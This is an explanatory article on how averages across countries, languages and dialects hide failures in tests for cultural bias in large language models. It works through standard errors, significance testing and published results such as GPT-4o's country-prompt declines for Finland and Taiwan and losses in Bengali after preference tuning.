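# How Averages Across Countries and Languages Hide Failures in Tests for Cultural Bias

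## How cultural bias is measured, and what an average can hide

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict the next word from a huge collection of text, and can then answer questions, translate and write. English dominates that text, and *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model absorbs the assumptions and social norms that come with it. Researchers call a model culturally biased when it systematically represents or serves some cultures better than others. For example, the opinions it expresses may be close to those of Finns and far from those of Jordanians, or it may reason well in French and badly in Idoma, a language of Nigeria. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) put survey questions to five of OpenAI's GPT models, and all five gave answers typical of English-speaking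 and Protestant European countries.

Developers who try to reduce this bias often test the result in dozens of countries or languages and publish one average score. That average may rise even when the scores for a few countries fall sharply. If developers score each country separately, some of the drops they find will be due to chance in which questions the test included. Below, "group" means any country, language, dialect or demographic category that gets its own score.

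### Surveys, translated questions and stereotyped sentences

One way to measure cultural bias is to give a model survey questions and compare its answers with those of people in different countries. Researchers for the World Values Survey, an academic project, ask large representative samples in some 120 countries and territories the same questions about family, religion, politics and trust. Tao and colleagues used ten questions that underlie a well-known map of national values, whose two axes run from survival to self-expression and from traditional to secular values. Each country is a point on the map, as are the model's answers, and they measured bias as the straight-line distance between the model's point and a country's. When the prompt named no country, GPT-4o's point was 0.20 units from Finland's and 4.10 from Jordan's.

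Other studies compare more than a single point per country. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) uses 160 questions in 59 countries to compare the share of people choosing each option with the probability the model gave it. Its score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, so a perfect match scores 1. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) scores single answers and gives partial credit. On a four-point scale, for example, an answer one step away from the real respondent's earns two thirds of a point. All these scores are limited because a model's answers to a questionnaire may not predict how it behaves in ordinary conversation, as Tao and colleagues concede.

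Another approach is to ask questions that have right answers, and to ask the same ones in many languages. More than 350 researchers in over 65 countries built *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday common sense. One part has 103 questions, each with four possible answers, in 131 language varieties. Native speakers checked every translation, but some questions still became ambiguous. In at least 25 of the languages, the verb for "dissolve" is also the verb for "melt", which ruined a question about sugar. The team dropped six questions from every language for ambiguities of this kind. Translated questions also reveal little about local knowledge, so the test has a second part, with 100 questions per language that speakers wrote from scratch, many about local food and customs. That part suits each culture better but makes languages harder to compare, since one set of questions may be more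 difficult than another.

To test a language model for stereotyping, a tester writes pairs of sentences that are identical except for the group they name, such as "The German guest arrived exactly on time" and "The Brazilian guest arrived exactly on time". This requires no survey or answer key. The model assigns a probability to each sentence, and the tester counts how often the version that fits the stereotype gets the higher one. A model with no preference would favour that version in half of the pairs, so the ideal score is 50%, and 30% is as far from it as 70%. Averages are especially misleading on this scale because scores above and below 50% can cancel out. A model that scores 70% on sentences about one nationality and 30% on sentences about another averages 50%, the ideal score.

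### Why developers report one number

Developers can try to improve these scores in several ways. The simplest is to change only the prompt, for instance by telling the model to answer as a person from Jordan would. Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as survey answers from the countries concerned. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers with the better one marked, and trains the model to make answers like that one more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and a second model learns from their comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. These training methods all adjust internal numbers that the model uses for every country and language, so a change meant to help one group can harm another.

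Fine-tuning has become the standard way to reduce cultural bias, according to Zhang and colleagues. Researchers usually report its gains as one aggregate score, which is understandable because an engineer choosing between two versions of a model needs a single number to rank them, and a company with customers in many countries wants to announce that its method reduces bias "across 40 countries". Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Déjà Vu*, call the plain average over languages and tasks the go-to approach in multilingual testing.

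The phrase "across countries" is ambiguous, however. It can mean in every country, as in *PLURAL* (2026), where a fine-tuned model's error against national value profiles fell in each of five countries, by between 15.7% in Japan and 27.7% in India. But when a study publishes a single figure for 40 countries, the phrase may mean only that the average improved.

### Thirty-six gains and four losses

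The mean is usually a macro-average, the mean of the group scores with every group counted equally. This protects small groups to some extent. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, imagine a test with 90 items from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets everything right for A and everything wrong for B is correct on 90% of the items, but its macro-average is 50%, which makes the failure hard to miss.

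The protection fades as the number of groups grows. Suppose that a developer fine-tunes a model and tests it in 40 countries. Accuracy rises by 3 percentage points in 36 of them and falls by 12 points in the other four. The change in the macro-average is

(36 × 3 − 4 × 12) / 40 = (108 − 48) / 40 = 1.5 points.

The developer can truthfully report that the average rose by 1.5 points, just as it could if every country had gained 1.5 points. Even if each of the four countries had lost almost 27 points, the average would still have risen.

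Published results show the same pattern to different degrees. Among the nine models that Jian and colleagues compared, GLM-4-9B matched national survey answers best on average, but its accuracy varied across countries by 4.9% of its mean, compared with 2.9% for ChatGLM3-6B, the most even model. Some commercial models from early 2026 averaged above 90% on the translated questions of *Global PIQA*, but even the best of them had a 68-point gap between its best and worst languages. No model got more than 33% right in Ekpeye, another Nigerian language, where guessing would get 25%.

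An average can also improve because a model has stopped distinguishing between countries. Zhang and colleagues found that after one round of fine-tuning, the agreement between Google's Gemma-2 and survey respondents rose by about 2 points. But their measure of how much the model's answers differed between people from different countries fell from 17.5 to 0.5, compared with 37.9 for the real respondents. The model had learned to give nearly everyone the same popular answer, which can raise a macro-average if that answer is common in enough countries.

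The obvious remedy is disaggregated evaluation, which reports a score for each group alongside or instead of the overall score. The US Food and Drug Administration has required drug makers to break down trial results by age, race and gender since 1998. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) cites this requirement as a precedent for its own proposal that every released model come with a short document giving its results for each group, with confidence intervals where possible. The paper already uses the term "disaggregated evaluation", although *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) credits the term to later work by Barocas and colleagues (2021).

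The best-known example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, using portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. Overall accuracy was between 87.9% and 93.7%, but error rates were 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Publishing such a breakdown remains voluntary under the model-card scheme. *Position* (2026), which treats unfairness in generative models as a failure of evaluation, proposes a successor to the model card that would make it compulsory.

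### How exact is one country's score?

Forty separate scores would settle the matter if each of them were exact. But a test contains only a sample of the questions that its makers could have asked, and another hundred of the same kind would have given a somewhat different result. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that unlimited test data would give. For questions with a right and a wrong answer, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula, where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions:

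standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n).

If a model correctly answers 70 of a country's 100 questions, its score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 9 points, to either side of the score, from 61% to 79%. About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true score.

A hundred questions per group is realistic. *Global PIQA* uses sets of that size and lists this among its limitations. The 33% in Ekpeye, for example, has an interval from about 24% to 42%, which includes the 25% that a model would get by guessing. Kreutzer and colleagues found fewer than 500 prompts per language in most of the multilingual test sets they surveyed. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. At 70% accuracy, narrowing the interval to plus or minus 3 points takes about 900 questions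 in each country.

The average is much more precise than a single country's score. If each of 40 countries has its own 100 questions, the random errors partly cancel, and the standard error of the mean is 4.6 / √40, or about 0.7 points.

That figure is correct only if the countries' results are independent, and they are not when every country gets the same questions in translation. A question that is unusually hard in Thai is probably hard in Turkish as well, so averaging cancels less of the error. Miller corrects for this by treating all versions of one question as a cluster. On MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages, the correction raised the standard error of the mean from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between two languages' results on the same question. With the same correlation among 40 countries, the standard error of the mean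 would be about 2.5 points, more than three times the 0.7 that the simple formula gives. The mean is still more precise than a single country's score, but by much less than the number of countries suggests.

### Forty tests and two false alarms

Testing each country separately can produce false findings. Researchers conventionally call a change significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large in no more than 5% of cases. Suppose that fine-tuning changed nothing in any of 40 countries, and that the developer runs 40 independent tests. On average, 40 × 0.05 = 2 of them will still show a significant change. The probability that none will is 0.95^40, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one false finding is about 87%. On average, half of these false findings will be declines. A critic who looks for countries where scores fell will therefore often find one, even if the method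 did no harm.

A real loss can also go undetected. If accuracy in one of the four countries that lost 12 points fell from 70% to 58%, and each measurement used 100 new questions, the 95% interval for the change would run from a loss of 25 points to a gain of 1. Because the interval includes zero, the test would not count the decline as significant. Even if nothing had changed in any of 40 countries, the largest apparent loss would average about 14 points, which is more than the real loss of 12. Asking the model the same questions both times narrows the interval, often considerably, but there is still a trade-off between avoiding false alarms and detecting real losses. The usual corrections for multiple tests set a stricter threshold, which prevents false alarms but makes real losses harder to detect.

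The conflict is greatest for small groups. Herlihy and colleagues describe a medical test set of 5,000 patients that includes only six Hispanic women over 80. Six people are too few for a useful interval estimate. Evaluators often drop such groups or merge them into an "other" category, where an average again hides their results.

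## Telling GPT models which country to answer for: results in 107 countries

Tao and colleagues tested whether naming a country in the prompt reduces cultural bias for 107 countries and territories. They used five models that OpenAI released between May 2020 and May 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. But the researchers published a score for every country, so readers can compare the average with the individual scores.

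### From ten answers to one distance

The ten survey questions cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, political priorities and the qualities children should learn. Tao and colleagues condensed the answers with principal component analysis, a method that replaces many related variables with a few new ones while keeping as much of the variation as possible. The map's two axes keep 39% of the variation. A country's point is the average position of its respondents in surveys from 2005 to 2022.

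The researchers first asked each model to answer as "an average human being" of no stated nationality. They then named a country, with prompts such as "You are an average human being born in Thailand and living in Thailand". Small changes to a prompt can alter the answer, so they used ten wordings, such as "typical person" or "individual" in place of "average human being", and averaged the ten resulting points. They tested GPT-3 with only one wording because OpenAI withdrew the model before they could try the others. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choice, to zero and ran each prompt once.

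Without a country in the prompt, a model has one default point on the map, and its 107 bias scores are the straight-line distances from that point to each country. With country prompts, it has 107 points, and the researchers measured the distance from each one to the country it was meant to match. A shorter distance than the default counts as an improvement for that country, and a longer one as a decline.

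### The average and the countries behind it

Naming the country reduced GPT-4o's mean distance by 35%, from 2.42 to 1.57, but the distance shrank in only 76 of the 107 countries (71.0%). In the other 31, it stayed the same or grew. The results for all five models follow.

| Model | Mean distance, no country named | Mean distance, country named | Reduction | Countries that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
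| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 0.28 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 0.52 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 1.04 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 0.94 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 0.85 | 71.0% |

Which model responded best to the prompt depends on the measure. GPT-4o ended up closest to the survey data on average, GPT-4's average distance fell the most, and GPT-4-turbo improved in the most countries. GPT-3 improved in more countries than GPT-4o, but its average distance fell by only a third as much, so most of its gains must have been small. The abstract Tao and colleagues published in *PNAS Nexus* in September 2024 gives only the share of countries that improved, 71% to 81% for the three later models, and does not mention that GPT-3 did as well by this measure.

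Neither the mean nor the share shows how badly some countries did. These are the five largest declines with GPT-4o, together with the result for Jordan:

| Country or territory | No country named | Country named | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 | +2.23 |
| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 | +2.13 |
| Andorra | 0.21 | 2.26 | +2.05 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 | +2.03 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 | +1.54 |
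| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 | −3.74 |

When asked to answer as a Finn, GPT-4o gave answers about as far from Finnish opinion as its default answers were from opinion in the average country. Such failures barely affect the mean. In the five countries where the match got worse, the distance grew by a total of 10 units, while the net reduction over all 107 countries was about 91 units. Leaving those five out would raise the mean reduction only from 0.85 to 0.99.

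### What the significance test covers

Tao and colleagues tested the reduction in distance with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, and the p-value was below 0.001 for every model. The test uses one number per country, the distance without the country prompt minus the distance with it. It ranks these differences by absolute size, from 1 for the smallest to 107 for the largest, then adds up the ranks separately for countries where the prompt reduced the distance and countries where it increased the distance.

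The ranks add up to 107 × 108 / 2 = 5,778. If country prompts were as likely to lengthen a distance as to shorten it by the same amount, the sum for each direction would be about 2,889, with a standard deviation of about 322. A p-value below 0.001 requires a sum at least 3.29 standard deviations away, so the ranks of the declines can total at most about 1,830.

A result like this is good evidence that gains outweighed declines across the whole set of countries, but many countries could still have declined. The p-value would be below 0.001 even if 59 of the 107 countries had declined, as long as every decline was smaller than every gain. The same is true if the 18 largest changes had all been declines and the rest gains.

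The test provides no evidence either way about any single country. Finland contributes one difference, −2.23, and we can't tell from a single number how much it would vary if someone repeated the measurement. Even for the whole set, the p-value is probably too small, because the calculation treats countries as independent. Neighbouring countries often have similar values, and a model that misjudges one is likely to misjudge the others.

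### Why Finland could hardly gain, and why Taiwan is different

Four of the five largest declines were in European countries within 0.6 units of GPT-4o's default. Finland started 0.20 units away, so a perfect country prompt could have improved its score by only 0.20, but the score could get worse without any such limit. Jordan started 4.10 units away, so its score could have improved about twenty times as much. English-speaking and Protestant European countries have the least to gain from any change because the default is already close to them.

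This explains why Finland did not gain, but not why its result got so much worse. GPT-4o could have kept Finland's score at 0.20 by giving the same answers as before. Instead, naming Finland in the prompt changed the model's answers far too much, moving GPT-4o's point by at least 2.43 − 0.20 = 2.23 units.

Taiwan does not fit this explanation. It started 2.40 units from the default, almost exactly the average for all countries, so there was plenty of room for improvement. The prompt moved GPT-4o's answers by at least 1.54 units but left them even further from Taiwanese opinion. The most likely explanation is that the model had learned an inaccurate picture of what people in Taiwan think. Newer models seem to share this weakness. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested four of them in 40 countries, and Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were among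 the five countries with the largest errors.

### Would a country get the same score again?

All these comparisons assume that a country's score is a stable property of the model. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested that assumption on five models of the GPT-4o generation. In one experiment, they took 180 survey questions with four ordered answers and changed only the layout, either by reversing the order of the options or by asking for the full text of an answer instead of its number. The change in layout often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the answers of 15 countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

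A second experiment asked about values indirectly. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked the models which applicant they preferred. For several of the six cultural dimensions, the preference changed significantly when the models had to give reasons first, or when the researchers gave them the role of career coach instead of hiring manager.

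In a third case, whether the results differed between countries depended on the answer format. Earlier research had found that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries and found a similar ranking when the model had to choose a side. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time, so all 11 countries scored the same.

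Khan and colleagues also tested whether a few cultural dimensions are enough to characterise a country. They grouped 65 countries by their scores on six dimensions, then regrouped them using only some of the six. With one or two dimensions, the groups resembled the full grouping barely more than random groups would. This was true of both the human survey data and the models' answers, so the difficulty of summarising a country with so few dimensions comes partly from culture itself. This limits what a map based on ten questions can show, because a model could come close to Jordan on those ten and be far off on another ten.

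The test of country prompts gave a much worse result than the map did. In this test, the models answered the 180 questions for each of 15 countries. With a prompt from earlier research, their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as the countries' answers were from each other. A prompt optimised by a program reduced the ratio to 1.94. Even then, another country's survey results would, on average, have been a better guide to a country's views than the models' answers.

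Part of the gap is probably due to the method. A national average usually falls between two answer options, but a model has to pick one, so even a well-informed model would miss the average by some amount on most questions. Errors on separate questions can also cancel out when a researcher condenses the answers into two coordinates, which makes the model's errors look smaller on the map than in a comparison over 180 questions.

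Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) provide more direct evidence about the map in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, which used the same ten questions with twelve models. They varied the wording, as Tao and colleagues had, but also varied the tone between neutral, friendly and combative. Changing the tone alone moved one small model, Mistral-7B, by 2.41 units, more than naming Finland added to Finland's distance. Another, Qwen2.5-3B, moved by only 0.11. Tao and colleagues averaged over ten wordings, but all ten have the same neutral tone, so the averaging does not remove this kind of error.

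Nguyen and Ahmad also calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

ratio = (spread over repeated runs + spread over wordings) / spread between models.

In 49 of 117 cases the ratio was above 1, which means that a model's answers varied more with chance and wording than the average answers of different models did from each other. For GPT-4o, the ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions. The ratio is deliberately strict. Adding the two spreads overstates the total noise if they are independent, and an average over many wordings is steadier than a single answer. Their prompts also did not name a country, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much the score for Finland or Taiwan would vary. But they are large enough that a change of a few tenths of a unit in a country's distance cannot safely be called a gain or a decline. The 71.0% figure was calculated by counting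 every such change as one or the other.

### Answers near the global average

A country can also score well just because its people's survey answers are close to the average across countries. Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, prompted ten models to answer a 24-question values survey as an average person from each of 20 countries. The survey measures six dimensions of culture, and on nearly all of them the models' answers for the 20 countries lay close together near the middle of the scale. India had the smallest error. Indian survey answers are close to the 20-country average, so a model that gives average answers for every country will have a small error for India without capturing anything specific to it.

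To correct for this, Sukiennik and colleagues divide a country's distance from the global average by the model's error for that country. A model that gave the global average for every country would score exactly 1, because its error would equal that distance. The United States scored 1.99 and India 1.02. Fifteen of the 20 countries scored below 1, which means the models' answers for them were, on average, less accurate than the global average would have been. The lowest scores were for Bangladesh (0.59), Portugal (0.62) and Turkey (0.66).

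The same reasoning applies to the fall in GPT-4o's mean distance from 2.42 to 1.57. All five GPT models lean towards self-expression values, so their defaults lie to one side of the map. Moving every answer towards the middle would shorten the distance to most countries even if the model had no information about them. It would also lengthen the distance to countries near the default, such as Finland. *Prompt and Prejudice* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, tested eight models on eight countries and found that a prompt could reduce the distance to a country without moving the answers in the right direction.

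Results from 2026 make it possible to estimate how much of the gain models could get just by giving answers at the centre of the map. Daryani and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus on a version of the map with smaller units, on which countries lie 0.40 from the centre on average. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 from the countries' positions, depending on the model. Naming the country reduced this to between 0.15 and 0.24. Answers at the centre of the map would have reduced it to 0.40, which is between 30% and 57% of the full reduction, depending on the model. The rest must come from answers that differ by country in roughly the right way.

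Naming the country removed 61% to 71% of these models' error, compared with 35% for GPT-4o. Newer models probably contain more information about each country, but the method also changed. Daryani and colleagues asked each model to estimate what share of a country's people would choose each option and averaged ten estimates, so an answer could represent a national average between two options. They found significant flattening in only two of the four models. In Claude's answers, differences between countries on the traditional–secular axis were 65% as large as in the survey. In Qwen's, differences on the survival–self-expression axis were 77% as large.

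### Everyday norms in 90 societies

The flattening of differences between societies is much stronger for everyday behaviour. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compares models' estimates with a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios, such as arguing at a party, from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated the average rating in each society. The differences between societies in the models' estimates were 43% to 49% as large as those in the survey.

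This study also shows how an average of good scores can hide a failure. Within a typical society, GPT-5's estimates for the 150 scenarios had a correlation of 0.86 with the survey, but much of that comes from predicting which behaviour people accept almost everywhere. When Eriksson and colleagues took one scenario at a time and compared the 90 societies, the average correlation was only 0.27. The best of the four models, Gemini, reached 0.33. Perfect estimates would have a correlation of about 0.90 rather than 1, because the survey averages contain sampling error.

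Eriksson and colleagues measured the share of respondents in each society whose ratings were further from the society's average than the model's were. For GPT-5 this share averaged 55%, so the model did slightly better than a typical local, but it ranged from 5% to 94% across societies. None of the four models reproduced the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether prompted in English or Arabic. This comparison is especially clean because respondents in both countries had filled in the same Arabic questionnaire.

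Errors were larger in less developed countries, but most of that pattern disappeared once the researchers controlled for how unusual a society's norms were and how much its ratings varied between scenarios. The survey has weaknesses, since its respondents were volunteers and about 70% were students, but restricting the comparison to students made almost no difference. The results may differ from those for the values map because published research often covers political and religious values, while people rarely write about everyday norms, such as whether it is acceptable to read a newspaper at a party.

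### Which countries gain from newer prompts

The pattern of large gains for Jordan and small ones for Western countries has persisted. Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the method of Tao and colleagues on five models that anyone can download. Naming the country reduced the mean distance for all five. It fell from 2.22 to 0.97 for Meta's Llama 3.3 and from 3.15 to 1.78 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

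Eren and colleagues then had a program repeatedly rewrite the prompt and keep the version with the lowest mean distance. They checked whether the result generalized by measuring it on countries left out of the search. The best version reduced gpt-oss-120b's mean distance further, to 1.36, but the handwritten prompt remained better for Llama 3.3. With the rewritten prompt, the result for Jordan improved by 4.29 units over gpt-oss-120b's default, and the result for the United States by 0.14. They report that some prompts improved the average while making particular countries or regions worse. This is expected when a program searches for the lowest mean, because a larger gain for one country outweighs a loss for another.

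The form of the request matters too. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four models 101 questions for 13 countries. Their prompts either said that the user came from the country, told the model to answer as if it came from there, or asked how someone from there would answer. They measured how much closer each prompt brought the answers to the country's survey results than a plain prompt in English did, on a scale where the largest possible distance is 1. GPT-5.4's answers were 0.031 closer when it was told to answer as a local, as in the prompts of Tao and colleagues, and 0.073 closer when it was asked to predict a local's answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers were 0.019 closer with either prompt.

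Asking for a prediction gave these gains by country:

| Country | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt, Jordan and Morocco (mean) | 0.114 | 0.088 |
| India | 0.093 | 0.042 |
| Russia | 0.081 | 0.032 |
| United States | 0.025 | −0.012 |
| Canada | 0.018 | −0.030 |
| Great Britain | 0.010 | −0.020 |
| Mean of all 13 countries | 0.073 | 0.034 |

Qwen improved on average but did worse in all three Western countries, where its answers improved on only about a quarter of the questions and got worse on about 40%. Finland had the same problem with GPT-4o, but Qwen's declines are much smaller relative to the scale. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that the three Western countries need small, selective changes, whereas the models are better at large, well-known contrasts such as the importance of religion.

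### What an interval for one country must include

Few of these studies give an interval for the change in a single country. Eren and colleagues report 95% intervals of about ±0.1 to ±0.2 for their distances, but these apply to the mean over countries. An interval for Finland alone would have to account for four sources of error.

Survey sampling is usually the smallest of these sources of error on the values map. If individual respondents' positions on one axis have a standard deviation of about 1.8 units, as the scaling of the map implies, a sample of 1,000 people gives a country's average a standard error of 1.8 / √1000, or about 0.06. The error is larger in smaller samples. Eriksson and colleagues had a median of 54 ratings per scenario and society, and sampling noise accounted for about a fifth of the variance between societies in their survey averages. The survey's date also matters.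 On average, the answers of the four models that Daryani and colleagues tested best matched surveys 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one, so part of a country's error may reflect changes in opinion missing from the model's answers.

The choice of questions can matter far more if the developer claims that a model represents Finnish values better, because ten questions are a small sample of those values. A claim about only these ten questions doesn't need to account for this. Models also refuse some questions, and not at random. Llama 3.1 declined to answer Nguyen and Ahmad's questions about homosexuality and abortion with every wording, and these are among the questions on which countries differ most.

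Prompt wording is the third source of error, as in tests for stereotypes. Researchers could already estimate this error for each country from the spread of the distances across the ten wordings that Tao and colleagues used. They would need more varied prompts to include the effects of tone and the order of the answer options. The last source is randomness in the model's output, which a researcher can measure by running the same prompt several times. Setting the temperature to zero hides most of this variation, but people who use the model at its normal settings will still encounter it.

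If the four errors are independent, their squares add up:

standard error = √(survey² + questions² + wording² + model sampling²).

As an invented example, suppose that for the change in one country's distance the four are 0.06, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05 units. The total is 0.43, and the 95% interval extends about 0.85 units to either side. Running a prompt thousands of times would achieve little, because removing the model's randomness entirely would reduce the total by less than 0.01. Using four times as many questions would halve the largest term and reduce the total to 0.26. With an interval of ±0.85, Finland's decline of 2.23 would be clear, but a measured decline of half a unit could actually be a gain.

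Random error also distorts short distances most. A distance cannot be negative, so noise in the model's position makes a country very close to it look further away on average. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 on each axis, a country that the model matches perfectly will have an average measured distance of about 0.38. Some of the apparent error for countries near a model's default may therefore be noise. A country prompt that makes the answers less stable can also worsen the measured match for these countries without changing the average answer.

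## Languages that lost ground in preference tuning and reinforcement learning

A country prompt affects only the conversation where it is used. Further training changes the model itself, so if the model gets worse in a language, it stays worse for every user until the developer trains it again. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, looked for such losses in nine open models. The models are now several generations old, but their developers released copies from successive stages of training, so the study can show at which stage a group gained or lost, which a comparison of two finished models cannot.

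### Nine models, before and after

Fine-tuning followed by preference tuning turns a base model, which can only continue a text, into a chat model. Ryan and colleagues tested two base models, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B, and four chat models built from them. Llama 2 Chat and Tülu 2 are built from Llama 2, and Zephyr and Starling from Mistral 7B. The researchers also tested Tülu 2, Zephyr and Starling as they were before preference tuning, but not Llama 2 Chat, because Meta has not released that version.

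The researchers used two tests in nine languages. Belebele has 900 multiple-choice questions per language about short passages, and the model only has to rank the right letter highest. In TyDiQA, the model must copy the answer to a question from a paragraph, and a separate program checks whether the copied words match the reference answer. People wrote the TyDiQA questions directly in each language, so every language has its own set, and *TyDi QA* (2020), the paper that introduced the test, therefore warns against comparing scores between languages. Comparing one language before and after training avoids that problem.

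On Belebele, scores rose significantly in most languages and fell significantly in none. On TyDiQA, Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, but Zephyr declined significantly in six of the nine. In Bengali, all four chat models did worse than their base models, by 12.7% for Llama 2 Chat, 9.7% for Zephyr, 8.2% for Tülu and 0.8% for Starling.

An average would mostly hide a large loss in one language. Only about 2% of the TyDiQA test questions are in Bengali, so a loss of 12.7 points there would lower the score over all questions by 0.3 points. It would lower the macro-average over nine languages by 1.4 points, but a gain of 1.6 points in each of the other eight would cancel that drop.

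### Larger gains for American English

A group can also fall behind while its own score rises. In a third test, the models read transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word without using certain forbidden words, and the other guesses it. The players were speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English, and the model had to name the word from the conversation. The base models were right only about 5% of the time (Llama 2) or 8% (Mistral 7B), whatever the dialect. Fine-tuning Mistral 7B raised accuracy by the following numbers of points:

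| Fine-tuned version | Indian English | Nigerian English | American English | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr before preference tuning | 15.2 | 20.3 | 29.3 | 21.6 |
| Starling before preference tuning | 20.3 | 27.9 | 36.3 | 28.2 |

The gap between dialects grew from about 1% to as much as 17.1%. Preference tuning then had a much smaller effect, though it gave Zephyr a further significant gain in American English only.

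Part of this widening was unavoidable. No group scored above 8% with the base models, so the gap between dialects could not exceed 8 points, and the scores could not have shown a large difference. Each group also played its own games, and some groups may have given clearer hints than others. The result is therefore good evidence that the finished chat models worked best for American speakers on this task, but weaker evidence that training created the whole difference. Yi, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, was an exception to the pattern, gaining 7.4 points in Indian English and only 4.0 in American English.

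The researchers found a similar shift in opinions, using 245 survey questions with answers from seven countries. Llama 2's answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerian than to American opinion, while Llama 2 Chat's were 3.5 points closer to American opinion. The models' answers were also closer to American than to Jordanian opinion, and that gap grew from 0.3 points in Llama 2 to 4.5 in Llama 2 Chat. Germany and Australia kept their positions relative to the United States.

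A skewed reward model, which predicts the answers people will prefer, does not necessarily skew the language model trained with it, at least on questions unlike those used in preference tuning. Ryan and colleagues gave Starling's reward model 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and ranked countries by the scores it assigned. This ranking correlated at 0.93 with American adults' ranking in a 2017 Gallup poll. But after training with this reward model, Starling ranked countries much as its base model did.

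### How firm is the Bengali result?

The public test portion of TyDiQA has 113 Bengali questions, according to both the catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, and *Cross-lingual Transfer for Automatic Question Generation by Learning Interrogative Structures* (2024). The Bengali set is the smallest of the nine, compared with 276 questions for Korean and 921 for Arabic.

If Ryan and colleagues used all 113 questions and their percentages are percentage points, Zephyr lost a net 11 questions and Starling lost one. The figures for the two Llama models do not correspond to whole numbers of questions (12.7% of 113 is 14.4), so some detail of the scoring or the test set must have differed from these assumptions, and the calculation below is approximate.

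Each chat model answered the same questions as its base model, so the right quantity is the paired difference. Only questions that exactly one of the two models got right contribute to it. If d is the share of such questions, Δ the change in accuracy and n the number of questions, then

standard error = √((d − Δ²) / n).

The study does not report d. The table gives the 95% interval for two plausible values, in percentage points.

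| Chat model | Change in Bengali | Interval if d = 20% | Interval if d = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | −12.7 | −20.6 to −4.8 | −24.1 to −1.3 |
| Zephyr | −9.7 | −17.7 to −1.7 | −21.2 to +1.8 |
| Tülu 2 | −8.2 | −16.3 to −0.1 | −19.8 to +3.4 |
| Starling | −0.8 | −9.0 to +7.4 | −12.5 to +10.9 |

Llama 2 Chat's decline is significant in both cases. Whether the results for Zephyr and Tülu are significant depends on how many answers changed, and Starling may well have improved. If the published percentages are relative to the starting score, the losses in points are smaller. For example, a 12.7% fall from an accuracy of 50% is 6.4 points, and the interval would include zero in both columns.

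All four models fell in Bengali, but this agreement could be due to chance, so it may not make up for the wide intervals. If training had no effect and each model were equally likely to rise or fall, all four would fall in a given language one time in 16. But Bengali was singled out because of its results, and the same thing could have happened in any of the nine languages. The chance of four declines in at least one of them is 1 − (15/16)^9, or about 44%. This figure somewhat overstates the role of chance, because Tülu and Starling rose in most languages, which made a fall less likely than a rise for those two models.

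The four results are also not independent. The declines of Llama 2 Chat and Tülu are both measured from Llama 2's score, so if Llama 2 happened to do well on these 113 questions, both declines look too large. The same is true of Zephyr and Starling, which are both compared with Mistral 7B. All four comparisons use the same questions, so a few unusual ones can affect every result.

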